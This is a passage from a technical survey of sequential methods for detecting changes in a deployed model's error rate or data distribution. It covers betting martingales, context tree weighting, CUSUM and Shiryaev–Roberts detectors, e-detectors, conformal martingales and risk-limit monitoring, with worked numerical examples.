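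They prove that if a strategy in this class has regret that grows more slowly than n, then with probability 1 its wealth grows at the highest rate that any strategy in the class can achieve, whichever alternative distribution is true. They also prove that no strategy in the class can have a mean time to alarm below ln(1/α) divided by that rate. Low-regret strategies approach this limit as α shrinks, provided that the logarithm of the best payoff isn't too heavy-tailed.

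The theorem assumes independent observations from a single distribution, and the limit is approached slowly. At α = 0.05, the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate is about twice the optimum. At α = 10⁻⁶, it is still 394 observations, compared with an optimum of 311.

Low regret matters in practice because some popular strategies don't have it. One of them, Online Newton Step, multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + γ(x − 0.1) in the running example, where x is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. It restricts γ to between −½ and ½, but the best value is 1.11. This restriction limits the growth rate to 0.0333 nats, so even a bettor who always used γ = ½ would need about 90 observations instead of 67. Waudby-Smith and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations, where Online Newton Step lagged when the null hypothesis put the mean at 0.4 or less and the true mean was 0.9. It did not lag when the null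 hypothesis put the mean at 0.3 or less and the true mean was 0.4.

### Changes in pattern

Suppose a model still errs on 10% of cases, but its errors begin to cluster. It now errs 40% of the time after an error and 6.7% of the time after a correct answer. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator forecasts only the overall error rate, which hasn't changed, so its forecasts don't help detect the change.

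Context tree weighting can exploit the clustering. Each model in its class is a tree that selects an error rate based on at most the last D observations. One tree might have three contexts: the last answer was wrong, the last was right but the one before it wrong, or the last two were both right. There are 677 such trees of depth 4 or less, and 458,330 of depth 5 or less. The algorithm takes a weighted average of the predictions from all of them, using a separate Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator for every context.

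A recursion makes this affordable. At each context, half of the capital follows the estimator for that context, and the other half goes to the two longer contexts that extend it by one observation:

P(context) = ½ P_KT(context) + ½ P(first extension) × P(second extension).

Each new observation requires only D + 1 updates. Veness and colleagues give the regret against a tree with s contexts as at most

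Γ + s × (½ log₂(n/s) + 1) bits,

where Γ is the number of bits needed to describe the tree's shape, and n is at least s. This bound, too, holds for every sequence.

For the clustered errors, the best tree has two contexts, and describing it within a maximum depth of 3 takes 3 bits. The divergence per observation is 0.0373 nats, so the delay formula gives about 310 observations. The extra flexibility adds little delay when it is unnecessary. If the error rate simply rises from 10% to 20%, the best tree has a single context, and context tree weighting needs at most one bit more than the plain estimator. The estimated delay increases from 139 observations to 156.

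### Changes in mid-stream

A monitor usually starts long before the change. After the change, its estimator averages over old and new data, so its forecast moves slowly towards the new rate. If the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator has already processed 1,000 observations at 10%, the estimated delay for a rise to 20% increases from 139 to about 460. After a million such observations, it is about 14,000.

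One remedy is to divide the capital among all possible starting times, for instance by giving start k the share 1/(k(k + 1)), and to start betting each share only at its starting time. For a change after a million observations, the small share raises the log growth needed for detection by only 27.6 nats, and the estimated delay is about 780 observations. For a change after 1,000 observations, the two methods are about equal.

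Koolen and de Rooij describe a family of forecasters that switch between models. The classic one, Fixed Share, uses a switching rate set in advance, and a badly chosen rate adds regret in proportion to the stream length n. Veness and colleagues let the switching probability fall as 1/t, where t is the time step. Their method's regret against the best sequence of N models with m switches is at most (m + 1)(log₂ N + log₂ n) bits.

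### What the false-alarm bound depends on

The bound on false alarms does not depend on the forecaster's regret. Suppose a forecaster always predicts a 50% error rate and bets against a null model of 10%. Her wealth is multiplied by 5 after each error by the deployed model and by 5/9 otherwise. These bets are fair under the null, so her false-alarm probability is at most 5% at a threshold of 20. But if the error rate rises to 20%, she typically loses about 14% of her wealth per observation. Similarly, in Clerico and colleagues' work on confidence sets, the error bound holds for any predictions made in advance, and better predictions only make the sets tighter.

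Low regret does not protect against a wrong null model. Suppose the developers assume that the normal error rate is 10% when it has always been 11%. Even though the rate never changes, the delay formula predicts an alarm from the Krichevsky-Trofimov bettor after about 16,000 observations, because the bettor has low regret on every sequence, including this one. The alarm correctly rejects the hypothesis that the rate is 10%, but it is not evidence of drift.

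Ramdas and colleagues avoid specifying the old rate. Their e-process for binary data, described earlier, divides the data's probability under a mixture of Markov chains by its probability under the best-fitting fixed rate. If the observations are independent, the best-fitting rate gives them at least as high a probability as the true rate, so the ratio never exceeds the wealth of a bettor who bets against the true rate. The false-alarm bound follows, and it extends to all exchangeable streams because an infinite exchangeable binary stream is a mixture of independent ones. The argument works for any mixture in the numerator.

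Only the test's power depends on the regret bound. The mixture uses one Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator after a 0 and another after a 1. After t observations, the logarithm of the ratio is at least the best Markov chain's log-likelihood advantage over the best fixed rate, minus ln t and a constant. If a Markov chain describes the data better than any fixed rate, this advantage grows in proportion to t and soon exceeds the ln t term.

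This e-process can also detect a single change in a stream of independent observations, even though such a stream has no memory to exploit. In the simulation that moved from 10% ones to 40% halfway through, a 1 is more likely to come from the second half. So over the whole stream, a 1 follows another 1 about 34% of the time but follows a 0 only 22% of the time, and the Markov chains use this difference to improve their predictions.

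Power is much lower for smaller changes. With equal stretches at 10% and 20%, the two figures are 16.7% and 14.7%, and the best chain gains only about 0.0002 nats per observation. Reaching the alarm threshold of 20 would take roughly 80,000 observations in all, half of them after the change. If the stream continues at the new rate, the old data matter less and the ratio eventually falls back towards zero. An alarm raised when the ratio first crossed the threshold remains valid, but someone who looks only at the latest value may find almost no evidence of the change.

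Ramdas and colleagues therefore sketch a version for change points. For each k, it runs one Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator up to observation 2^k and a fresh one afterwards, and gives the pair weight 6/(π²k²). For a rise from 10% to 20% after 1,024 observations, an expected-growth calculation gives a delay of about 650 observations, nearly five times the 139 for a bettor who knows the old rate and the time of the change. No method is certain to detect a single change, because the data before the change may by chance resemble the data after it.

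A test can reject exchangeability even when there is no drift. Ramdas and colleagues applied their Markov e-process to 4,404 days of rainfall records for North London, coding each day as wet or dry. It decisively rejected exchangeability, but wet days come in spells even in a stable climate.

### Compression in place of the unknown distribution

A universal code can also replace the unknown new distribution in the CUSUM test, which looks for the largest growth in evidence of a change since any earlier moment. *Sequential Change Detection through Empirical Distribution and Universal Codes* (Malik and Bansal, 2021) builds on an earlier test of this kind by Jacob and Bansal. The earlier test takes the old distribution's code length for the recent data and subtracts a universal compressor's code length and a penalty of λ bits per observation. The old and new distributions must both produce independent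 symbols from a finite alphabet.

The false-alarm proof uses Kraft's inequality, by which the sum of 2^(−length) over all sequences of n symbols is at most 1 for any decodable code of this type. From a single starting point, the chance of a false alarm at exactly the n-th observation is therefore at most α × 2^(−nλ), and summing over all n bounds the total chance of a false alarm by α/(2^λ − 1). The full test considers every starting point, and its average run length is at least γ(2^λ − 1), where γ is the threshold. As γ grows, the delay approaches log₂ γ/(divergence − λ), with the divergence in bits.

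The penalty is needed because a compressor may encode blocks of different lengths in unrelated ways, so the proof must add up the risk over all n. This makes small changes much slower to detect. In the running example, the divergence is 0.064 bits. A penalty of half that amount halves the growth rate and requires a threshold about 45 times higher to keep the single-start bound at 5%. Without counting regret, the delay rises from 67 observations to about 306. A forecaster that predicts one observation at a time doesn't need the penalty, because Ville's inequality covers all times at once.

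Malik and Bansal's paper adds a step, which is to estimate the old distribution from an initial stretch without change. The penalty must then also cover the estimation error, and the false-alarm bound gains an extra term, the probability that the estimate is off by more than a chosen tolerance. Raising the threshold doesn't reduce this term, so if it is 1%, the proof cannot guarantee an average run length above 100. For the proof to apply to a rise from 10% to 20%, the developers would have to know the old rate to within about 0.43 percentage points, which takes more than 18,000 reference cases for 95% confidence.

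### Monitoring a universal predictor

A universal predictor can itself be the deployed model. In *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Ng and Ciletti monitor context tree weighting as it predicts a stream. The method's regret bound holds for every sequence, but only relative to the best tree in its class. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities only if the source is stationary and one of the trees describes it. The average divergence from the truth then falls roughly as (ln T)/T over T observations. If the source has a longer memory than the trees allow, the predictor may match the best tree and still predict badly.

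The monitor converts each observation into a number u between 0 and 1. It adds up the predicted probabilities of all symbols less likely than the one that occurred, then adds a random fraction of the probability of the symbol that occurred. If the forecast is 80% for a 1 and 20% for a 0, a 0 gives a u between 0 and 0.2, and a 1 gives a u between 0.2 and 1. When every forecast is correct, the values of u are independent and uniform, and the monitor can use a test martingale to bet that they are not.

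The null hypothesis therefore combines two claims, that the source has not changed and that the predictor describes it correctly. Ng and Ciletti point out that growing wealth can mean that one or both claims are false. A predictor that is still learning also violates the null hypothesis, even if its model class contains the true source.

To distinguish drift from insufficient memory, the algorithm runs several martingales in parallel. One uses the power bet κu^(κ−1), which considers each u on its own. Two others use a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict from earlier values whether the next one will fall in the upper or lower half. One works on u and the other on conformal p-values computed from u. If the power bet passes its threshold, the algorithm diagnoses drift and restarts the predictor. Otherwise, if both transformer martingales pass theirs, it diagnoses insufficient memory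 and makes the trees deeper.

The diagnosis of drift relies on the proposition that, for a stationary source whose memory exceeds the depth of the trees, the expected payoff of the power bet tends to 1 as the predictor learns. From this, Ng and Ciletti conclude that if the power bet wins after a burn-in period, drift is the only possible explanation.

That conclusion does not follow, because Ville's inequality requires an expected payoff of at most 1 *given the past*, and the proposition establishes this only on average over all pasts. For example, a model might err on 100 cases in a row, get the next 900 right, and repeat this cycle forever. If the starting point is random, the stream is stationary. A predictor without memory settles on a 10% error rate, and the bet 0.5 u^(−0.5) has an average payoff of 1 over the cycle. But its payoff is typically about 2.6 on each error and 0.73 on each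 correct answer, so wealth grows rapidly during every run of errors. A bettor who starts at a random moment reaches a wealth of 20 nearly 40% of the time, although nothing has drifted.

The other diagnosis is uncertain too. Drift can produce patterns that a transformer exploits before the power bet reaches its threshold, and the algorithm would then deepen the trees instead of restarting them. Ng and Ciletti acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't wait after an intervention, so it may intervene again before the predictor has had time to learn.

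The experiments fit the intended diagnosis on short patterns. Trees of depth 3 could not capture a 12-bit sequence repeated indefinitely, and the power bet did not react. A bet on the correlation between values of u 12 steps apart detected the problem, but bets on gaps of 4 to 11 steps did not. In another experiment, with 20 runs, the pattern reversed at step 200. The power bet detected the reversal, while the correlation bet gained heavily from the missing memory but could not reliably reveal the shift.

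The transformer removes the need to guess the right gap but adds a long delay. In a stream where each bit depended on the bits 4, 13 and 17 places earlier, it found the rule in most of 20 runs, but only after more than 1,000 steps. When an alternative model is available, Ng and Ciletti recommend betting its forecasts against those of context tree weighting, with the ratio of the two probabilities as the payoff.

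A predictor that keeps learning also limits the time available to detect a change. In a simulated stream whose rate of ones fell from 95% to 5% after 100 steps, the wealth of the power bet rose soon after the change, then sank almost to zero as the predictor adapted. The corresponding conformal martingale levelled off sooner, before step 150.

Ng and Ciletti suggest using this lower sensitivity to avoid alarms at brief disturbances. They tested the idea on a stream with a burst of 20 ones and a later, lasting change, and judged from typical runs that a user could set thresholds to tell the two apart. They did not measure how often such thresholds would raise false alarms on new streams, or how often the complete algorithm would choose the right repair.

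## Proofs about detection delay in monitoring without an end

For an error rate that rises from 10% to 20%, the delay of 67 observations assumes that the bettor starts exactly when the change happens. If she starts 10,000 observations too early, she loses about 3.6% of her wealth per observation until the change, and then needs about 8,300 observations to recover the loss and bring her wealth to 20. A monitor without a planned end therefore has to restart repeatedly, and each restart is another chance of a false alarm. How much this adds to the delay depends on which false-alarm guarantee the developers give.

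### Two promises about false alarms

Developers can promise that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, or that the average run length is at least γ. An average run length is a poor guide to when the first false alarm will come. A rule that raises an alarm at either step 1 or step 20,000, with equal probability, has an average run length of just over 10,000. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* therefore adds a guarantee for its run-length detectors that the chance of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m/γ. With γ = 10,000, that chance is at most 5% in the first 500 steps.

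The guarantee about the probability of a false alarm is the stricter one. Some users might require only that the probability of an alarm before the change be at most α, whenever the change occurs. *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems Under Global False Alarm Probability* notes that this is equivalent to the same guarantee, because the change may occur arbitrarily late.

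### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The two classical detectors both use the likelihood ratio L of the newest observation, its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. In the running example, L is 2 after an error and 8/9 after a correct answer. The detectors start at 0 and update as follows:

CUSUM: C_n = L_n × max(C_{n−1}, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: R_n = L_n × (R_{n−1} + 1)

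CUSUM tracks the wealth of the bettor who started at the best time, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the wealth of the bettors from all starting times. After a correct answer and two errors, CUSUM is 4 and Shiryaev–Roberts is about 9.6. Losses don't build up in either statistic over a long quiet period, because CUSUM replaces any value below 1 with 1 before the next observation, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds a new unit of capital at every step.

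That fresh unit also gives the bound on false alarms. If nothing has changed, L averages 1, so the average of R grows by 1 per step. The average of R at the alarm therefore equals the average time to the alarm, called the average run length. An alarm requires R to be at least γ, so the average run length is also at least γ. The CUSUM statistic never exceeds R, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so the same threshold gives CUSUM an average run length at least as long. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reports a numerical comparison in which CUSUM was faster for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones.

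### Lorden's bound and his reduction

No detector with a given average run length has the shortest delay for every possible time of change, so theorists compare detectors by their worst-case delay. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed measuring this as the expected delay after the least favourable history, maximised over all times of change. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves the statistic at its minimum, as if monitoring had just begun. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this measure pessimistic and describe a milder one, which averages over the histories with no alarm before the change. CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under both measures.

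Lorden proved that, as γ grows, no detector with an average run length of at least γ can have a worst-case delay below approximately

ln γ / D,

where D is the divergence between the new distribution and the old, 0.0444 nats in the running example. CUSUM with threshold γ attains this limit. For γ = 10,000 the formula gives 207 observations, whether the change comes after ten observations or ten million.

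The formula is only a rough guide at this run length. A CUSUM threshold of a few hundred is enough for an average run length of 10,000, and standard approximations then give a worst-case delay of about 110 observations. Moustakides proved in 1986, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount, that CUSUM is strictly optimal when its threshold is tuned to give exactly the required average run length. This tuning requires exact knowledge of both error rates.

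Lorden's proof includes a general way to turn a sequential test into a change detector. The detector starts a new copy of the test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any copy does. If the test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the detector's average run length is at least 1/α. For a change at the very start, the detector's average delay is no longer than that of a single copy.

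If the monitor restarts after every alarm, each alarm comes from a different copy. At most a share α of the copies ever raise an alarm, so alarms are at least 1/α steps apart on average. A 5% test therefore guarantees an average run length of only 20 steps. Guaranteeing 10,000 steps requires running each copy at a level of 0.01%, which raises the wealth it needs from 20 to 10,000 and the detection delay from 67 observations to 207.

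### E-detectors

Lorden's argument assumes independent observations from one distribution before the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, remove that assumption by starting an e-process at every step instead of a test. The bound of 1 on each e-process's expected value must hold given the data before its start. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M with the property that, if nothing has changed,

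E[M_T] ≤ E[T] for every stopping time T.

The sum of the e-processes has this property because each one started by time T contributes at most 1 on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches γ, the argument for Shiryaev–Roberts applies again, so the average run length is at least γ. The proof also holds for dependent data if the e-processes are valid for them.

The maximum of the e-processes is also an e-detector, a counterpart of CUSUM. At the same threshold, it never raises an alarm before the sum does, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum unless the developers know enough about the old distribution to lower the threshold for the maximum. In the extreme case where the bettors never bet, the maximum stays at 1 forever, while the sum grows by 1 per step and raises an alarm at step γ without any evidence.

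Shin and colleagues also prove a bound on the worst-case delay that holds for every γ, not just in the limit. If the observations after the change are independent of the earlier ones and share one distribution, the delay is at most

ln γ / D + V / D² + 1,

where V is the variance of the logarithm of the payoff and D is its mean. In the running example with γ = 10,000, this comes to 207 + 53 + 1, or about 262 observations. Developers who don't know the new error rate can average several e-detectors with different bets, because the average is again an e-detector. Picking the best bet in hindsight generally breaks the guarantee.

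A broad null hypothesis lengthens the delay. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that the asymptotic delay depends on the divergence between the new distribution and the closest distribution that the null hypothesis allows. If the null hypothesis is "the error rate is at most 12%", a rise to 20% has a divergence of only 0.0259 nats, and the asymptotic delay for γ = 10,000 is 355 observations, even if the rate before the change was 10%.

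### The cost of a late change

A monitor can meet the stricter guarantee by dividing a capital of 1 among all starting times, as described earlier. Farran also gives the bettor who starts at step τ the share 1/(τ(τ+1)). To raise an alarm alone, she must multiply her share by τ(τ+1)/α. With α = 0.05, a bettor who starts at step 10,000 must multiply her share by about 2 × 10⁹ instead of 20. The natural logarithm of 2 × 10⁹ is 21.4, so the delay is 21.4/0.0444, or about 480 observations instead of 67.

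Shares that shrink more slowly reduce the cost. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use

ln 2 × (1/ln(τ+1) − 1/ln(τ+2)),

which is slightly less generous to the first few starts and more generous to late ones. The table gives the resulting delays for a rise from 10% to 20%, if each bettor knows both rates.

| Start of the change | Shares 1/(τ(τ+1)), α = 5% | Shares of Liu and colleagues, α = 5% | Average run length 10,000 |
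|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 275 | 249 | 207 |
| Step 10,000 | 482 | 383 | 207 |
| Step 1,000,000 | 690 | 505 | 207 |

The figures in the last column look better than they are. The time to the first false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so a detector with an average run length of 10,000 has a 63% chance of raising a false alarm before a change at step 10,000. By step 1,000,000, it will have raised about a hundred false alarms.

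No choice of shares can remove the growth in the other two columns. Liu and colleagues prove that if the false-alarm probability is at most α, then for every large t there is a time of change between t and 2t with an expected delay of order at least ln(t/α)/D. This holds even if the detector is given both distributions. The proof divides the steps between t and 2t into windows about as long as the delay. The chances of a first false alarm in these windows add up to at most α, so in at least one window the chance is at most α divided by the number of windows. To keep the chance that low, the detector needs correspondingly strong evidence before it reacts within that window.

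Limiting the chance of a false alarm over a model's whole life requires less detection delay when the model has a planned end. If a model will retire after 10,000 observations, a detector with an average run length of 200,000 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm during the model's life, by the m/γ bound. The detector's asymptotic delay is 275 observations, whenever the change occurs. *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) considers a finite horizon whose length isn't given to the detector, and proposes a CUSUM threshold that rises with the logarithm of time.

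If a conformal test martingale is started only once, its detection delay can grow much faster than the logarithm of the time before the change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* gives an example in which the delay grows in proportion to that time. In a simulation of a shift by 1.2 standard deviations, with 50 streams for each time of change, restarting the martingale reduced the median delay by a factor of up to about 350.

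### How a long quiet period entrenches the bets

The delays in the table assume that each new bettor knows the best bet from her first observation. A monitor that has to learn its bets, such as Farran's PITMonitor, takes longer. PITMonitor watches the calibration of a model that predicts a whole probability distribution for each outcome. For each case it computes U, the probability the model gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. If a shop's model gave a 90% probability to selling at most 40 loaves and the shop sold 40, U is 0.9. A perfectly calibrated model produces uniform values of U. But the null hypothesis is only that the values are independent draws from some fixed distribution, so stable miscalibration does not violate it.

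PITMonitor ranks each U among all values so far, which gives a conformal p-value, and bets with a histogram of the earlier p-values. If there are ten bins and 15% of the earlier p-values fell into one of them, that bin pays 1.5. Every bin starts with a count of one, so no payoff is zero. With e_t as the payoff at step t, the monitor's wealth is

M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + 1/(t(t+1))).

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, except that each step adds a shrinking share of capital instead of a new unit. Farran proves that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. After step t, the shares not yet bet add up to 1/(t+1). With them included, total capital starts at 1 and every bet is fair, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. M is always smaller than the total, so the same bound holds for M.

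Now suppose that the histogram has B bins and holds m p-values from the quiet period and n from after the change. The payoff in bin b is B(1 + A_b + C_b)/(B + m + n), where A_b and C_b are the numbers of old and new p-values in that bin. If each new p-value falls into bin b with probability θ_b, then C_b is nθ_b on average. Averaging over the bins gives Farran's formula for the mean payoff:

1 + a(B + m)/(B + m + n) + sn/(B + m + n).

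Here s = B Σ θ_b² − 1 measures how unevenly the new p-values fall. The alignment is a = B Σ θ_b q_b − 1, where q_b is bin b's share of the histogram at the time of the change. The p-values from before the change are uniform, so a is usually close to 0 after a long quiet period. The mean gain per bet is then at first only about s × n/m.

Suppose there are ten bins and the new p-values are spread evenly over the upper five, so that s = 1. A bettor who knew this would double her wealth at every step. After 100 new observations, the histogram's mean gain is 9% if the quiet period lasted 1,000 observations and 1% if it lasted 10,000. Adding up these gains gives a delay of about 200 observations after the shorter quiet period and 680 after the longer one, compared with 24 and 31 for the bettor who knew. Fresh starts don't solve the problem, because every start uses the same histogram.

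Chance can lengthen the delay. After 10,000 observations without a change, the share of p-values in the upper half typically differs from 50% by half a percentage point. If the share is 49.5%, the alignment is −0.01, and the mean payoff stays below 1 for the first 100 observations after the change.

These calculations treat the distribution of the new p-values as fixed, but it drifts back towards uniformity as new data join the reference. Suppose the scores shift upwards by one standard deviation. A new score exceeds 76% of the old scores on average, but only half of the other new ones. The mean p-value is therefore

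(0.76m + 0.5n)/(m + n).

With 300 old and 300 new scores, it has already fallen to 0.63, while with 10,000 old scores it is still about 0.75. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also reports that this contamination is strongest after early changes. A growing reference is therefore most harmful when the quiet period is short, while an entrenched histogram is most harmful when it is long.

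### Keeping the reference fixed

A fixed reference sample prevents contamination but, as explained earlier, its random peculiarities can cause false alarms. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, correct for this by charging a fee on each bet. Let p be the share of reference scores that do not exceed the new score. Up to a scaling constant and a small smoothing term, the payoff is

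1 + η(p − ½) − |η|ε,

where η sets the direction and size of the bet. The fee rate ε is the half-width of a band around the reference sample's cumulative distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains the true distribution everywhere. For a sample of n scores, one standard choice is ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 0.039 for 1,000 scores and δ = 10%. If the band does contain the true distribution, the mean of p in the absence of a change lies within ε of one half, so the fee cancels any advantage that the bettor could get from the sample's peculiarities.

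The false-alarm probability is guaranteed to be at most α only if the band holds for the reference sample. Liu and colleagues account for the possibility that it doesn't with an overall bound of α + (1 − α)δ, which is 14.5% for α = 5% and δ = 10%. Setting both α and δ to 2.5% lowers the bound to 4.9% and widens the band only from 0.039 to 0.047.

To use a fixed reference, the method must assume that the reference scores and all later scores before the change are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The deduction also makes small shifts undetectable. With 1,000 reference scores and ε = 0.039, no constant bet can gain from a shift in the mean of a normal distribution by less than about 0.14 standard deviations, or from a change in variance of any size that leaves the average of p at one half. Shaer and colleagues tested the method on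 photographs with artificial corruptions, such as blur, and found that it outperformed the usual growing reference once the sample held at least 500 images.

Their betting rule still loses wealth in quiet periods, although it skips the smallest bets. When Liu and colleagues simulated a shift of one standard deviation, the rule's median delay rose from 24 observations for an immediate shift to 216 for a shift after 4,000 quiet observations. Liu and colleagues' detector treats each bet as a portfolio of cash, a bet on higher scores and a bet on lower scores. It starts a new universal portfolio at every step, with the slowly shrinking shares described above. Each portfolio uses only the data after its start, so a long quiet period doesn't make its bets slow to change. After 4,000 quiet observations, the detector caught 90% of the shifts within 72 observations, while the older rule needed 245.

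Liu and colleagues also prove that their detector's expected delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length. The constants in this theorem are far too large for planning, and for the simulated shift the bound comes to roughly 16,000 observations. Computation also limits endless use, because even their fast algorithm needs memory proportional to the square of the stream's length. PITMonitor's wealth recursion, by contrast, takes the same small amount of computation at every step.

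*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* avoids the need for a confidence band by calculating exact odds for the next score's rank. A reference sample of n scores leaves n + 1 gaps in which a new score can land. If the distribution has not changed and c of the t new scores so far have landed in a given gap, the next one lands there with probability (c + 1)/(n + t + 1), so a bet at these odds is fair. But the odds are updated with the live data, so the payoffs after a change shrink towards 1 once the new scores far outnumber the reference scores.

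### When the old error rate is an estimate

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts require the distribution before the change, which developers usually have to estimate. If a model errs on 100 of 1,000 reference cases, the estimated error rate of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Suppose a CUSUM threshold is tuned for an average run length of 10,000 cases before a false alarm at a 10% error rate. If the true rate has always been 11%, the usual approximation gives an average run length of about 4,000. If it has always been 9%, the approximation gives about 30,000, and the monitor detects changes more slowly than it needs to.

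The guarantee on the probability of a false alarm also weakens. For a single bettor with payoffs of 2 and 8/9 and a threshold of 20, the bound on false alarms rises from 5% to about 10% if the true rate is 11%. At 11%, her wealth still tends to shrink, and a false alarm becomes certain only when the true rate is about 14.5% or more. For a monitor with fresh starts and shares of 1/(τ(τ+1)), a false alarm is already certain at true rates above 12.1%. The bettor who starts at step τ needs her wealth to grow by a factor of about τ²/α, and at these rates the chance of this falls more slowly than 1/τ, so the chances over all starts add up to infinity.

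Developers can guard against this by testing against the upper end of a confidence interval, here about 12%, instead of against the estimate. Bets that are fair at 12% lose money on average at any lower rate, so the false-alarm bound holds whenever the true rate is 12% or less. Using the upper end raises the asymptotic delay from 207 observations to the 355 calculated above, for an average run length of 10,000.

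## Monitors that track a model's errors, with and without labels

A test against an upper limit of 12% ignores every change that leaves the error rate below the limit, which is often what developers want. It avoids the needless alarms that a test of exchangeability raises for benign shifts, but it can also miss a real problem. If a diagnostic model gets worse for children and better for adults, its overall error rate may not change.

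The risk depends on the true answers, so the obvious monitors need a label for every case. Others need only a few labels or none, but those that need none rely on an assumption that nobody can check without labels.

### A bound on the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare a model's risk in use with its source risk, which is its risk on the kind of data the developers tested it on before launch. If R_i is the expected loss on the i-th case after launch, the average of R_1 to R_t is called the running risk. The null hypothesis is that it never exceeds the source risk by more than a tolerance ε:

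(R_1 + … + R_t) / t ≤ R_source + ε for every t.

Neither side is known exactly, so the monitor works with bounds. From a fixed sample of labelled source data, the developers compute an upper bound U, which falls below the true source risk with probability at most δ_S. As labels arrive from the deployed model, the monitor updates a lower bound L_t on the running risk. The chance that L_t *ever* exceeds the running risk is at most δ_T. The monitor raises an alarm when

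L_t > U + ε.

The false-alarm probability is at most δ_S + δ_T, because a false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong. If both bounds are right and the null hypothesis is true, then L_t ≤ running risk ≤ R_source + ε ≤ U + ε, so the monitor raises no alarm.

The loss has to be bounded. With an unbounded loss, such as the logarithmic loss, one case in a million could have a larger loss than all the others combined, and a thousand ordinary cases would not reveal this. Error counts and the Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, are bounded. The squared error of a numerical forecast is bounded only if the outcomes are. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider that assumption reasonable for rainfall but perhaps not for financial losses.

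The cases must also be independent, but they need not come from one distribution, so the proof covers a stream that drifts continuously. The betting-based lower bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas found most powerful assume that the risk in use is constant, so for a drifting risk they use an empirical Bernstein bound, which adapts to the variance of the losses and allows their mean to change. Labels may arrive late or in batches, though a late label delays the alarm.

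In their main simulation, the example with two overlapping Gaussian classes described earlier, the classifier's source error is 12.7%, and a shift counts as harmful if it raises the error above 17.7%. With 1,000 source cases, U is about 2.5 points above the estimated source risk, so the alarm line is typically near 20.2%. A shift that raises the error to 19% is therefore harmful, but the monitor usually won't raise an alarm, however long it runs. Only more source data can narrow the gap between the harm threshold and the alarm line, and halving it takes about four times as many cases.

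Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the method on handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points and 50 runs for each of three corruptions: blurring the digit, drawing a zigzag across it, and moving it within the image. Only moving the digit consistently raised alarms. Moved digits look the least damaged to a human eye, so judging the shifts by appearance would not have predicted this result.

### Why a running average reacts slowly

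In another of their simulations, the share of class 1 starts at 25% and rises by ten points after every 200 cases. The classifier's current error rate passes 17.7% after 400 cases. But the running risk also includes the early cases, when the error rate was lower, so it passes 17.7% only after about 945. An alarm at the 700th case would be false under this null hypothesis, even though the current error rate would have been above 17.7% for 300 cases.

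The wait grows with the length of the good period. Suppose a model has erred on a share p of its first m cases and then errs on a share q, while the limit is c. The running risk reaches the limit after a further

m × (c − p) / (q − c)

cases. If the model processed 10,000 cases at 10% and the limit is 15%, a rise to 20% takes another 10,000 cases to register, and a rise to 40% takes 2,000. A sharper estimate cannot shorten this wait, because until then the null hypothesis is true.

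Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest Lorden's reduction as a remedy, because the copies of the test that start late use few old cases. However, the reduction guarantees only an average run length.

### Betting against a limit at every step

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, drop the running average from the null hypothesis. They assume instead that at every step, the expected loss given everything that happened before is at most a fixed limit. A bettor plays against this hypothesis, and each loss multiplies her wealth by

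1 + λ × (loss − limit).

Losses lie between 0 and 1. She chooses λ before she learns the loss, and keeps λ between 0 and 1/limit so that her wealth cannot become negative. With a limit of 10% and λ = 1.11, an error doubles her wealth and a correct answer multiplies it by 8/9, as in the earlier examples. Under the null hypothesis, the expected payoff given the past is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality her wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

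This proof does not require independence. Suppose a model errs on 12% of the cases that follow an error and on 6% of the others. Its errors cluster, so the stream is not exchangeable, and a suitable test will eventually reject exchangeability. With a limit of 15%, the null hypothesis of Timans and colleagues is still true, because the expected loss on the next case never exceeds 12%, whatever the earlier outcomes.

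In another respect, their null hypothesis is stricter than a limit on the running risk. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases on weekdays and 30% at weekends. If traffic is even, its average error rate is about 12%. If monitoring also starts on a Monday, the running risk never reaches 15%, even though the error rate exceeds 15% every weekend. An alarm at a 15% limit would therefore be correct under their null hypothesis but false under one based on the running risk. A shop that counts the year's total mistakes may prefer the running risk, but a hospital probably would not accept good weekdays as compensation for bad weekends.

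The bettor needs a rule for choosing λ. Timans and colleagues use

λ = (m − limit) / (v + (m − limit)²),

where m and v are the mean and variance of past losses. They set λ to 0 when the formula gives a negative number and cap it at half the permitted maximum. For an error rate of 20% and a limit of 10%, the formula gives 0.59, about half the best value. The loss of speed is modest. Wealth grows by 0.0365 nats per observation instead of 0.0444, and a bettor who already knew m and v would take about 82 observations to reach 20 instead of 67.

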